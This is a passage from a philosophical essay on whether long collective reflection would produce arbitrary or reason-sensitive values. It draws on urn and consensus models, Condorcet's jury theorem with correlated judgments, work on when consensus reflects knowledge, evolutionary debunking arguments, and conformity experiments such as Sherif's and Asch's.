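
Small changes to the rules can remove this dependence on early accidents. Suppose that whenever someone draws a ball, she adds 1,000 balls of its colour and one of the other colour. This is a version of Friedman's urn, and Pemantle reports that its share of red always tends to exactly one half. *Interacting Urns on Directed Networks with Node-Dependent Sampling and Reinforcement* (2023) has a similar result for groups. If at least one person sometimes misreports her opinion, and influence can travel from anyone to anyone, then each person's opinion settles at the same value in every run. A group can be repeatable in this way without being sensitive to reasons. Friedman's urn ends at one half because its rule treats the colours alike. The 2023 paper also gives formulas for how strong a planted participant, or bot, must be to bring about a chosen set of final opinions. With the same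 bot in every run, the variance between runs would be 0, although a different bot could have led the group to different opinions.

### Groups and people reflecting alone

People's accidents can be compared to measurement errors when people reflect separately. Suppose one person's final view has variance σ² across the different upbringings and reading orders she might have had. If n people reflect alone, and their accidents are independent, the average of their conclusions has variance σ²/n. Averaging four people's conclusions therefore halves the typical error of one person, and it takes sixteen people to halve it again. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a blog post about 2,231 players who made predictions, reports a similar pattern. Only six players did better than the crowd, and a player's predictions improved most with the first few opinions she added to her own.

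When the members talk to one another, they may learn a great deal, but accidents of the conversation can also affect them all. If these accidents are independent of the members' own quirks and add a variance of τ², the total variance is σ²/n + τ². A larger group reduces the first term but not necessarily the second. If σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, one person alone has a variance of 4, a group of ten has 1.4, and a group of ten billion has almost exactly 1. The group's result is less arbitrary than one person's, but most of the ten billion people make almost no difference to how arbitrary it is. Whether τ² stays the same as a group grows depends on how its members interact. It would shrink if no conversation could affect more than a few people, but not if everyone followed the same public discussion.

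Discussion can also make people's values more arbitrary than they would have been alone. Suppose two people are evenly torn between U and V, and each would end at 50 per cent in every run if they never spoke. If they talk under Melchionna's rule, and each starts with the same small amount of experience as Tariq and Helen, they end in agreement, but at a point that could be anywhere.

Voting can have a similar effect. Suppose 1,001 people each toss a coin, and then everyone adopts the majority's side, even if it led by only one toss. If this is repeated many times, the share of heads before the vote is close to half in nearly every run. After the vote, the group is unanimous for heads in half the runs and for tails in the other half, so its choice is exactly as arbitrary as a single coin toss.

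Neither averaging nor conversation removes an influence that all the members share. If something in their common culture makes every trustee's rating two points too low, any weighted average of their ratings will also be two points too low, because the weights add up to one. When judgments are correlated but not identical, averaging removes only part of the error. Comparing runs can expose a shared influence only if some of the runs begin with people who lack it.

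Since disagreement and arbitrariness can vary separately, there are four possible combinations:

| | Low arbitrariness: runs end alike | High arbitrariness: runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disagreement** | Students who work through Euclid's proof all accept that there are infinitely many primes, in whatever order they study it. | Tariq and Helen come to share one leaning, which could have been any other. |
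| **High disagreement** | Herders want the common left open and crop farmers want it fenced, for the same reasons in every run. | A town divides between two views, 71 to 29 in one run and 20 to 80 in another, as in Pólya's urn. |

The herders and farmers show why disagreement should not be treated as a fault in itself. They understand their situation and would divide the same way if they discussed it again. If a charismatic speaker persuaded them all to fence the common, and another could as easily have persuaded them all to leave it open, their agreement would be more arbitrary than their division, because it would depend on which speaker they heard.

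### What the models leave out

In these models, the quality of a view has no effect on what happens. Swapping the colours in Pólya's urn would not change how it behaves. DeGroot's trustees can never end above 9 or below 0, so if the best answer were 10, they could never reach it, whereas people in a real discussion sometimes come to a view that none of them held at the start. The trustees' weights are also fixed. Omar keeps giving Ruth's opinion a weight of 40 per cent even if he catches her in an elementary mistake, and he doesn't notice when the opinion he hears from Pia is partly based on his own. Golub and Jackson acknowledge this rigidity and treat the model as a first approximation. The models therefore show that people can agree on arbitrary conclusions, but not how arbitrary their conclusions would be if they exchanged reasons.

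Defenders of a long reflection could reply that reasons steadily influence what people come to value, and that over thousands of years even a weak influence would outweigh early accidents. To model this with the urn, suppose the case for red is better, so that anyone who draws red adds two red balls, while anyone who draws black still adds only one black ball. Red then grows faster, and its share tends to 100 per cent in every run, whatever the early draws were.

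This is a good reply, but it depends on the size of the advantage. If red's advantage is only one per cent, a million draws will raise the ratio of red to black by only about 15 per cent above the level set by the early draws. The advantage would eventually outweigh the early accidents, but perhaps not within any period that a civilisation could wait. The reply also works only if the better view spreads faster. A view might have the same advantage because it is flattering or easy to remember, and then every run would converge on it for a reason unrelated to its merits.

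The order of events still matters in models that come closer to real discussion. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's *Anchoring in Deliberations* (2018) shows that the consensus reached by members with limited reasoning powers depends on the order in which they speak. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy's *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* shows that early speakers can have more influence than later ones even when all members are fully rational.

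In *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, the political scientists Chung and Duggan (2020) model the exchange of reasons directly, using a set of arguments that each rank the possible positions. In what they call constructive discussion, a position replaces the current one if some argument favours it. Once someone has used an argument to support a position, the group may reuse that argument only to support a position it ranks even higher. This rule keeps the group from going round in circles. Chung and Duggan prove that the discussion must end in unanimous agreement on a position that at least one argument ranks top.

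Suppose a district has to decide how to use a piece of land that is now a farm. A nature reserve ranks top on the argument from wildlife, a quarry on the argument from jobs, and the farm on the argument from food. If people raise wildlife, then jobs, then food, the group moves to the reserve, then to the quarry, then back to the farm, where it stops because nobody has another argument to raise. If they raise jobs, then food, then wildlife, it stops at the reserve. If they raise wildlife, then food, then jobs, it stops at the quarry. In all three cases, everyone has heard and accepted the same arguments. Chung and Duggan conclude that such an outcome is "to an extent arbitrary", because under general conditions any position that ranks top on some argument could have been the final one.

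They do find a form of discussion that avoids this. Two debaters with exactly opposite preferences choose which positions and arguments to bring up, each trying to steer the result her own way. If both argue as well as they can, the debate ends at the same compromise whatever position it started from. If one debater ranks the reserve first, the farm second and the quarry last, and her opponent ranks them in reverse, the district keeps the farm. But the compromise depends on who is debating. If one debater ranked the farm first, the reserve second and the quarry last, and her opponent again ranked them in reverse, the same arguments would lead to the reserve.

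## When agreement is evidence, and how shared bias weakens it

People can agree on a view for reasons unconnected with its merits, but they also agree because they have noticed the same thing. If everyone at a bus stop says that the last bus has gone, that is a good reason to stop waiting, even though people in crowds sometimes copy one another. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an agreement supports a view. It is the probability of the agreement if the view is right, divided by its probability if the view is wrong. Someone who doubts that values can be true may read "right" as "better supported by reasons than its rivals".

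### What another person's agreement adds

A child has a rash that is as likely as not to be measles, so the odds of measles are 1 to 1. Dr Amin diagnoses measles in 90 per cent of the children who have it and in 10 per cent of those with other rashes. If she diagnoses it in this child, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 90/10, or 9, to get 9 to 1. Dr Berg is just as accurate, and his mistakes have nothing to do with hers. If he examines the child separately and also diagnoses measles, the odds rise to 81 to 1.

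Now suppose that Berg signs whatever Amin writes. He would have agreed with her whether or not the child had measles, so the ratio for his agreement is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even if a thousand colleagues sign in the same way. But if Berg reads Amin's note and then looks at the child himself, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Say he confirms 95 per cent of her correct diagnoses and half of her mistaken ones. The ratio is then 1.9, and the odds rise to about 17 to 1.

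The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), reports that Alvin Goldman made the same point about experts. If a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement deserves no more trust than the guru's own opinion, but someone who thinks critically about a view before accepting it is partly independent. Miller thinks Goldman's test undervalues discussion. Experts who argue with one another often reach better conclusions than they would alone, and a large group can divide up work that no one person could finish. In a later book, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, he also argues that even a reflective, open-minded person cannot shed all her biases without other people's criticism. So discussion may make every member more likely to be right while making each extra member's agreement weaker evidence.

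### Condorcet's theorem and correlated judgments

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting large groups. Suppose people vote between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to choose the right one, and the votes are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, in a group of 11 about 75 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

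Adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right when each voter is more often wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters had only a 0.4 probability of being right, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time. Most free men in ancient Athens saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a larger assembly of them would have been even more likely to approve of it.

Complete agreement would also be suspicious in Condorcet's model. If 101 independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, we should expect about 61 of them to choose the right answer. The probability that they all do is less than one in a billion trillion. If they were unanimous, we would have to conclude that the question was much easier than we had thought, or that the votes were not independent. We would have to draw one of the same two conclusions about a civilisation that ended in complete agreement on hard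 moral questions.

Judgments are correlated when people tend to err in the same direction, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. Suppose n people each estimate some quantity, each estimate has variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m people with independent errors it is σ²/m, as before. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judgments the n correlated ones are worth:

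m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about five.

| People | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 5.0 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 | 5.0 |

However large a group is, if its members' judgments have a correlation of r, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that of 1/r independent people. If the ten billion people in MacAskill's long reflection had moral judgments correlated at 0.2, their agreement would be about as strong as that of five people who had thought separately. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes, but the loss is similar. Five independent voters who are each right with probability 0.6 produce a correct majority about 68 per cent of the time, which is not much better than one voter's 60 per cent.

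The correlation that matters is between people's errors, and we can't measure it just by comparing their opinions. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a survey of the field, Miller notes that it is often unclear whether a real group meets Condorcet's conditions, or how anyone could find out. We can find errors in weather forecasts by comparing them with the weather, but to check someone's moral judgments we would have to use our own, which may contain the same errors.

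### What explains an agreement

The argument from common consent, an old argument for the existence of God, starts from the fact that so many peoples have believed in a god. In "Consensus Gentium", Thomas Kelly argued that the weight of such agreement depends on how independently the believers reached their view. If one missionary converted forty villages, the fortieth village's belief adds little to the evidence from the first. Forty villages that had never heard of one another would provide stronger evidence. Even so, people in all forty might have separately come to believe in a god for the same bad reason, that they were afraid of death.

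Bernard Williams asked what best explains people's agreement, as well as whether they reached it independently. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that scientists can hope to converge on an answer, and that the best explanation of their convergence will be that the answer represents how things are. Astronomers in rival countries agree that Jupiter has moons, partly because light from the moons reaches their telescopes. Williams thought we could have no such hope in ethics, at least for very general claims. People might well come to agree, but he thought it would be a mistake to say that they agreed because of the moral facts.

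Williams made some allowance for concepts such as cowardice, which describe and evaluate at once. People who share the concept can agree that a soldier was a coward because they saw him run away, and Williams was willing to call this knowledge. But reflection might lead them to give up the concept, as many people have given up judging women by their chastity. A less demanding test than Williams's would require only that the reasons for a view explain why people hold it, as Euclid's proof explains the student's belief about primes.

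Miller also argues that we may infer that a consensus rests on knowledge if knowledge explains it better than anything else does. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds the cheese gnawed similarly infers that there is a mouse, because a mouse explains both. Miller identifies three other explanations of consensus that we have to rule out.

A group can agree on the right values by luck. A man who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but he could easily have been wrong. If the fathers in a village had all beaten their sons into honesty, the sons' values would be right by the same kind of luck.

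Another is what Miller calls *epistemic misfortune*, in which people are systematically misled and have almost no chance of correcting themselves. Darwin relied on the belief, widespread in his time, that "savages" were less intelligent than Europeans, and Miller doubts that an upper-class man brought up in Victorian England could have seen them differently. Miller is less forgiving of Darwin's view that women were less intelligent than men, since Darwin knew women as able as the men around him, and some of his contemporaries were already arguing for equality. Misfortune may be even harder to escape when it affects values. Later evidence could show that Darwin was wrong about the facts, but something that distorts people's values may also distort what they count as evidence against those values.

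The last is *non-cognitive consensus*, in which people agree to present a view for some purpose that doesn't depend on its truth. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about what levels were safe. According to Miller, who takes the case from John Beatty, they feared that physicists would take over the subject if the geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Moral agreements are especially likely to be non-cognitive, because people often seek them to live together, win an election or end a war. There is nothing wrong with agreeing for these reasons, but such an agreement is not evidence for the principles it states.

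Aviezer Tucker argued that shared knowledge best explains a consensus when the group is large and uncoerced and its members have no interest, ideology or bias in common. Miller objects that different biases can lead different people to the same conclusion. For example, doctors agreed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory, which blamed bacteria, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies did not want to replace years of antacids with a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize. Miller's survey adds a moral example. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental doctrines but all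 reject homosexuality, and he thinks their agreement makes the view no more credible.

Tucker could answer that many separate biases will rarely all favour the same view. Miller replies that a consensus need not be unanimous. If each of 100 people is 95 per cent likely to accept a view, the probability that all of them will is only about 0.6 per cent, but the probability that at least 90 will is about 99 per cent. This reply is weaker than it seems because it assumes that everyone already leans strongly in the same direction, which Tucker finds unlikely. The history of ulcers shows that people can share such a leaning, but not how often they do.

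### Whether Miller's conditions apply to values

Miller proposes that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus that meets three conditions. He developed these conditions for scientific consensus, which can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Social calibration* requires the members to mean the same thing by what they say and to share standards of evidence. The 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo produced a consensus document that left terms such as "reproductive rights" and "women's empowerment" open to different readings. Physicists are better calibrated. They disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations, so we can tell what they agree on.

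Moral terms aren't defined by equations, so people can agree on a moral statement and mean different things by it. Two people may agree that everyone deserves a dignified death, though one wants better hospices and the other wants assisted suicide. We can clear up some of this ambiguity by asking people about many particular cases. It is harder to settle what counts as evidence. To agree on whether her horror is evidence, a utilitarian and the woman who recoiled at the hanging would also have to settle much of the moral question.

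*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view, and that the members are not ignoring or suppressing evidence that doesn't support it. If a pattern shows up under several types of microscope, it probably isn't caused by a fault in one of them. Miller requires only apparent agreement because scientists have no neutral way to weigh different kinds of evidence against one another.

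The case against slavery seems to meet this condition. Former slaves described what it had done to them, and people have condemned it on grounds of happiness, rights and religion. But moral arguments are less independent of one another than microscopes are. In reflective equilibrium, a person's principles fit her judgments because she has adjusted them to fit each other, so the fit is not independent support for either. Similarly, a technician who adjusts a new microscope until its picture matches the old one's learns nothing more about the sample from the match.

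*Social diversity* requires that different sorts of people share the consensus. Miller imagines scientists agreeing that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, with several kinds of studies supporting them. Then we learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but we would now want to know whether researchers without such funding agree. Diversity also guards against influences nobody has thought of, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. And it brings in people who may think of alternatives the others missed.

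Jacob Stegenga disagrees that diversity is necessary. In Miller's account of their dispute, Stegenga holds that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can restrain people's biases, and that too much diversity may even get in the way. This is reasonable for drug trials, but ethics has no comparably rigorous methods, so it has to rely more on the variety of people taking part to restrain bias. For example, if every landowner in a county agrees that labourers are better off without the vote, and supports this from scripture, history and economics, the labourers still need to be asked.

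Miller argues that when the consensus on a view fails these tests, it gives us no additional reason to accept the view. The view may still be true, and the people who hold it may have excellent reasons, but we would have to look at those reasons to judge it.

### Biases that evolution may have given everyone

Asking the labourers helps only if they lack the landowners' bias. All human beings may share some biases, and Sharon Street described the most worrying candidate in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argued that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that we have more reason to help our own children than to help strangers, and that we should return favours. Ancestors with such tendencies left more descendants. Jeroen Hopster notes in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that Street makes this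 claim about basic tendencies, not about every considered moral judgment, which culture and reflection have also influenced.

Street's dilemma is for moral realists, who have to say whether evolution's influence on our values had anything to do with the moral truth. If it did not, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have given us true values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes. The alternative is that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because there is a simpler explanation. A mother who feels she must feed her baby will feed it, and the baby will be more likely to survive, whether or not there is an independent truth about what she ought to do. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value it, not that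 nothing is valuable.

If Street is right about the influence of evolution, universal agreement that parents should put their own children first has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since we would expect people to agree on this even if it were wrong. She also argues that reflection does not easily remove this influence, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, which evolution has also influenced. Comparing runs of the reflection process would not help either, since the influence would be present in all of them.

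One realist reply, from David Enoch, assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution has pushed us towards values that help us survive, so on that assumption it has also pushed us roughly towards the truth, and this is no coincidence. But evolution would have led us to believe that survival is good even if it weren't. Enoch's reply therefore resembles the one about luck in Vavova's pet-therapy experiment.

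Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), compares ethics with mathematics. Numbers do not cause anything, including our beliefs about them, but we can still form those beliefs reliably. So even if moral truths do not cause anything either, we may still be able to know them. This removes one objection to realism, but the comparison is imperfect. An ancestor who saw three lions go into a cave and two come out would have been in danger if he could not subtract, so it is easy to see why evolution might have favoured getting simple arithmetic right. It is harder to see why it would have favoured correct beliefs about slavery. Huemer's main reply is that evolution cannot explain the values most people now hold, and he uses history to support this claim.

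### The worldwide movement towards liberal values

Huemer uses "liberal" to mean an outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion. He argues that humanity has been moving towards it for centuries. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable now. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

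Genes can't have changed fast enough to explain this. Huemer sees no reason to think that American racists began to have fewer children in the 1960s. He doesn't think cultures drifted this way by chance either, since attitudes to war, torture, slavery and women's suffrage all moved in the same direction almost everywhere. He proposes that at any time some people see their society's moral errors slightly better than their neighbours do. They persuade others, and the next reformers start from a better position. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Once people had accepted his view, it was easier for someone else to argue for tolerating atheists too. On this account, slavery ended because it was unjust, in the sense that people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so its injustice made its abolition predictable.

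Moral convergence supports realism only if it would have been less likely without moral truths for people to discover. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* makes this point against Michael Smith, who had also argued that past moral convergence is evidence of moral facts. If people can come to agree through causes that have nothing to do with reasons, a realist needs separate evidence that they agreed for the right reasons. Hopster's earlier *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* (2018) concludes that the strongest empirical case against realism has to explain our values by history as well as evolution.

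In his reply to Huemer, Hopster argues that the trends are much less independent than they look. Opposition to slavery was historically entangled with opposition to racism. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights, and the Indian independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together at the United Nations, soon after a war that had affected many of them. A change that appears on nine issues in a hundred countries may therefore provide only a few independent observations. As Hopster acknowledges, these connections explain why so many changes went in the same direction, but not why they went in that particular direction.

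Writing for Forethought, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give three explanations that do not require people to have discovered any moral truth. The first is that there may have been a single wave of change, which could easily have been a different one. If the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. On this explanation, liberal values would be arbitrary even if everyone came to hold them. Pointing out how much better our values are than those of the past would not refute it, because we learned our standards from the same history. People brought up after a German victory might also see their own history as progress.

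Another possible explanation is that liberal values suit industrial economies. Hopster cites Nigel Pleasants, who argues that the campaign to abolish slavery succeeded only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative, although people had questioned the morality of slavery long before the campaign gained momentum. Huemer's objection to such explanations is that aristocrats, the richest and most secure people of the past, were not at all liberal. But *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a society's wealth can have effects that personal wealth does not. For example, rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. The post favours growing wealth over moral learning as the explanation, and doubts that moral opinions vary less today than they did thousands of years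 ago.

If the economy explains the change, liberal values are less contingent than if a single wave explains it, because any society that industrialised would tend to adopt them. But they might still be insensitive to reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the trend might not continue once AI has left human labour with no economic value. A realist can still accept Pleasants's history. People who depend on slaves have a strong motive not to see what is wrong with slavery, and wage labour may have weakened that motive. We would expect the same timing of abolition whether the economy changed people's values or removed an obstacle to seeing the truth.

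The remaining explanation is pressure to conform. Trade is easier and war less likely between countries that share a moral outlook, so globalisation gives countries a reason to become more alike. Many countries abolished the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may be sincere and have good arguments, but the fact that so many of them agree is very weak evidence that polygamy is wrong. Such pressure spreads whatever values the powerful already hold, so it doesn't explain how Britain came to oppose the slave trade.

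Like Huemer, Hopster thinks that reasoning also played a part, though the two disagree about moral realism. People dislike being caught in an inconsistency. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind about one. Hopster argues that demands to treat like cases alike drove many of the movements for equality, and that this requires no moral truths independent of what people think. He admits that such demands can also make people less inclusive, since they can become consistent by caring about fewer beings. But if arguments from consistency changed people's minds, then people hold liberal values partly for reasons, and those values are to that extent less arbitrary, even if moral realism is false.

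The treatment of animals gives some indication of how much moral arguments achieve without protest from those affected. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that slaves, women and colonised peoples protested, went on strike and organised on their own behalf, which chickens cannot do. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now kill some 200 million chickens a day. Huemer could say that moral knowledge comes slowly and that animals are next, as atheists were after Locke. But if moral insight had been the main cause of the changes he describes, we might have expected animals to be treated better by now. Their treatment is easier to explain if much of the progress depended on people who could demand it for themselves.

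## Experiments in which conformity and authority produced agreement

Psychologists can give many small groups the same task and see whether the groups reach the same answer, whereas nobody can rerun the last two centuries to see whether the world would move towards liberal values again. Psychologists can also control what each person hears from the others, which helps them detect *conformity*, adopting a view because others hold it and not because of the reasons for it.

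### Judging a light that does not move

In a completely dark room, a small, fixed point of light seems to drift, because the viewer can see nothing else to compare its position with. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif (1935) used this illusion to study how people judge something when nothing they can see settles the answer. He told participants that the light would move, showed it for a few seconds and asked how far it had moved. Nineteen people each made 100 estimates alone. Each person's estimates clustered around a particular distance, but that distance differed between people, with medians ranging from about a third of an inch to nearly ten inches.

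Sherif then tested sixteen groups of two or three people, who called out their estimates in the same room. In half the groups, the members had first judged the light alone. Among the pairs who began this way, the partners' median estimates differed by an average of 4.4 inches when they judged alone, but by only about half an inch in their third session together. The other pairs agreed closely from the first session, and when they later judged the light alone, the partners' medians still differed by less than an inch. Sherif found that each group formed its own norm, the distance around which its estimates centred. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them.

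In the first session of one group of three, each member's most common estimate was zero, which was correct. One of them held a finger between his eye and the light, noticed that the light did not cross it, and asked the experimenter whether the light was really moving. Before the second session, the experimenter told the group to keep their bodies still. Each member's most common estimate then rose to four inches, and it stayed there even when each of them judged the light alone. The three also agreed more closely on four inches than they had on zero.

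### Norms that pass from one generation to the next

Sherif's groups met for only a few sessions. A reflection lasting thousands of years would outlive everyone who began it, so it also matters whether an accidental norm survives after newcomers replace its founders. Jacobs and Campbell tested this in 1961 with the same illusion. MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), describe the version in which the norm started strongest. Three of the four people in the room were plants, who posed as participants but gave the answers the experimenters wanted. They said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people in groups without plants said about 4. After each round of estimates, which counted as one generation, a plant left and a real participant arrived, until no plants remained.

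Jacobs and Campbell had expected that such a strong start might create a lasting tradition. Instead, the estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches in every version of the experiment, and the number of plants made little clear difference. Newcomers tended to guess somewhat lower than the people they were learning from. But some exaggeration survived for several generations after the last plant left.

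MacNeil and Sherif thought the planted norm had been too implausible to last. It was very high and covered only an inch, whereas honest estimates usually vary over about seven. They repeated the experiment with norms seven inches wide. The plants' estimates ranged from 9 to 15 inches in the moderate version and from 15 to 21 in the extreme version. In groups without plants, the medians stayed between 4 and 6 inches for eight generations. They call this the natural norm, and they measure how arbitrary a planted norm is by how far it is from the natural one.

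The table gives the group's median estimate and the share of the newest member's estimates that fell within the planted range.

| Generation after the last plant left | Moderate norm: median (inches) | Moderate norm: newcomer's estimates in range | Extreme norm: median (inches) | Extreme norm: newcomer's estimates in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 93% | 16.5 | 55% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 82% | 12.5 | 23% |
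| 4 | 9.5 | 70% | 7.7 | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 | 29% | 6.5 | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 25% | 6.0 | 0% |

The extreme norm decayed much faster. Taking the natural norm as 4.5 inches, groups with the extreme norm lost nearly three quarters of their exaggeration between the first generation and the fourth. Groups with the moderate norm took until the eighth to lose just over half of theirs. By the fourth generation, no participant had ever met a plant, yet the groups with the moderate norm still gave estimates about twice as high as people who had started without an imposed norm. These results come from only two groups of high-school boys in each version, so the exact rates may not be reliable.

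The plants' influence faded as new people joined, which could encourage someone who hopes that reflection removes accidents. But the natural norm was wrong too, because the light never moved. The newcomers experienced the same illusion, which drew every group towards roughly the same false answer. *Transmitting functions*, a documentation page for Dallinger, a software platform for online experiments, describes a similar result from Kalish and colleagues (2007). Each participant learned how two quantities were related by studying the previous participant's answers, and over time the answers reverted to what the learners were already inclined to believe. Replacing the members of a group can therefore remove the founders' accidents and leave a bias that everyone shares.

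Newcomers may also have no reason to abandon a norm if the alternatives are no better. MacNeil and Sherif report an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in which three people who could not communicate each chose a number, trying to make the three numbers add up to a target. They could use any of at least 25 procedures. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a difficult one, then replaced the members one at a time for eleven generations. The groups with difficult procedures had switched to easier ones by the fourth generation. Those with easy procedures kept them to the end, although others would have been just as easy. Groups learned from experience to drop difficult procedures, but the experimenters' choice determined which of the easy ones a group used.

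Outside the laboratory, people sometimes keep clearly inconvenient norms. MacNeil and Sherif mention English spelling, which is awkward largely because Norman-French scribes spelled English words by French conventions. But American soldiers' custom of addressing officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?") almost disappeared within a year after the country entered the Second World War, when large numbers of civilians joined the army.

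### Lines and political opinions

People judging a light in the dark have little to go on except what others say. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, a question they could easily answer for themselves. Several accomplices gave the same wrong answer aloud before the real participant spoke. The 123 real participants gave wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of the trials in which the accomplices did. In 44 close replications covered by a later review, the average was 25 per cent.

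Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence* (2023), repeated the experiment with 202 people, mostly students, at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five confederates of the experimenters and answered fifth. The confederates answered correctly in four of the ten trials, and participants made almost no mistakes in those. In the other six, participants agreed with the confederates' wrong answers 33 per cent of the time on average, though the figure was 10 per cent for one set of lines and 47 per cent for another. Other participants, who received a Swiss franc for each correct answer, agreed with the wrong answers 25 per cent of the time.

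Franzen and Mader then asked everyone five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For each question, they randomly assigned participants to hear the plants answer either yes or no.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Said yes after the plants said yes | Said yes after the plants said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
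| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference was 38 percentage points. Participants would have come away with opposite impressions of student opinion on trade unions depending on which plants they met. Every participant heard the plants before answering, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the plants who said yes and how much from those who said no. Franzen and Mader also note that the questions were mild, that participants may rarely have thought about them, and that everyone in the room was a stranger. People might resist more on a question that mattered to them, or they might find it harder to disagree with friends.

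### Public compliance and private acceptance

Someone who agrees with a group aloud may still disagree in private. Psychologists call this *compliance*, and call it *acceptance* when the person comes to believe what the group says. At least some of the wrong answers about lines were probably compliance, because payment reduced the errors, and a franc could not have helped people who could not see which lines matched. It is harder to tell whether the answers to the political questions were compliance, because Franzen and Mader did not ask those questions again in private.

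In an earlier experiment by Richard Crutchfield, people answered anonymously. Among those who answered alone, 19 per cent agreed that free speech is a privilege that society may suspend when it feels threatened, compared with 58 per cent of those who believed that others had agreed. Anonymity reduces the fear of looking odd, so some of these people may have changed their minds, although the experiment had only 90 participants.

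In *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937), Sherif tested acceptance more directly by seeing whether people kept to a norm after the person who introduced it had gone. He paired the same plant with seven different people. The plant kept estimates of the light's movement around 2 inches with the first person, 3 with the second, and so on up to 8 with the seventh. In a second session, each participant judged the light alone. Their median estimates were 2.65, 3.77, 4.57, 5.21, 5.42, 6.18 and 7.83 inches, each within an inch of the norm the plant had set for that person.

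The participants as a group followed the planted norms more closely once they were alone. The share of their estimates within the plant's range rose from 67 per cent in the first session to 82 per cent in the second. The first participant wrote that he had resented his partner for giving so many equal estimates, and had perhaps gone to the other extreme to avoid being influenced. On the second day he felt more independent and thought his estimates were more accurate, but 47 of his 50 estimates were within the plant's range, compared with 41 the day before. Sherif suggests that people may hesitate to accept a suggestion in front of the person who makes it because they do not want to seem easily led. He also calls such norms fragile, and expected that they might break down if the participants went on judging for long enough.

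A group might hold a secret ballot to find out whether its agreement was genuine. Many members who had merely complied would vote against the view they had supported in public. But members who had come to accept the view through conformity would vote for it sincerely, so the ballot would not distinguish them from members persuaded by reasons.

### Parallel worlds

Researchers can test whether a group would reach the same agreement again by dividing similar people among several separate "worlds" in which they see only the choices of others in their own world. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in their 2006 Music Lab study. Participants could download songs by little-known bands, and each download moved a song up the chart that later participants in that world saw. Some songs that became very popular in one world were among the least popular in another.

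*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) used the same design to study political opinions. The researchers recruited 4,581 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, for two experiments. In the first, they divided 2,271 people at random among ten worlds and surveyed them on whether they agreed with 20 statements about subjects such as cryptocurrencies, great books and robot lawyers. They chose statements on which people were unlikely to already have firm or partisan opinions.

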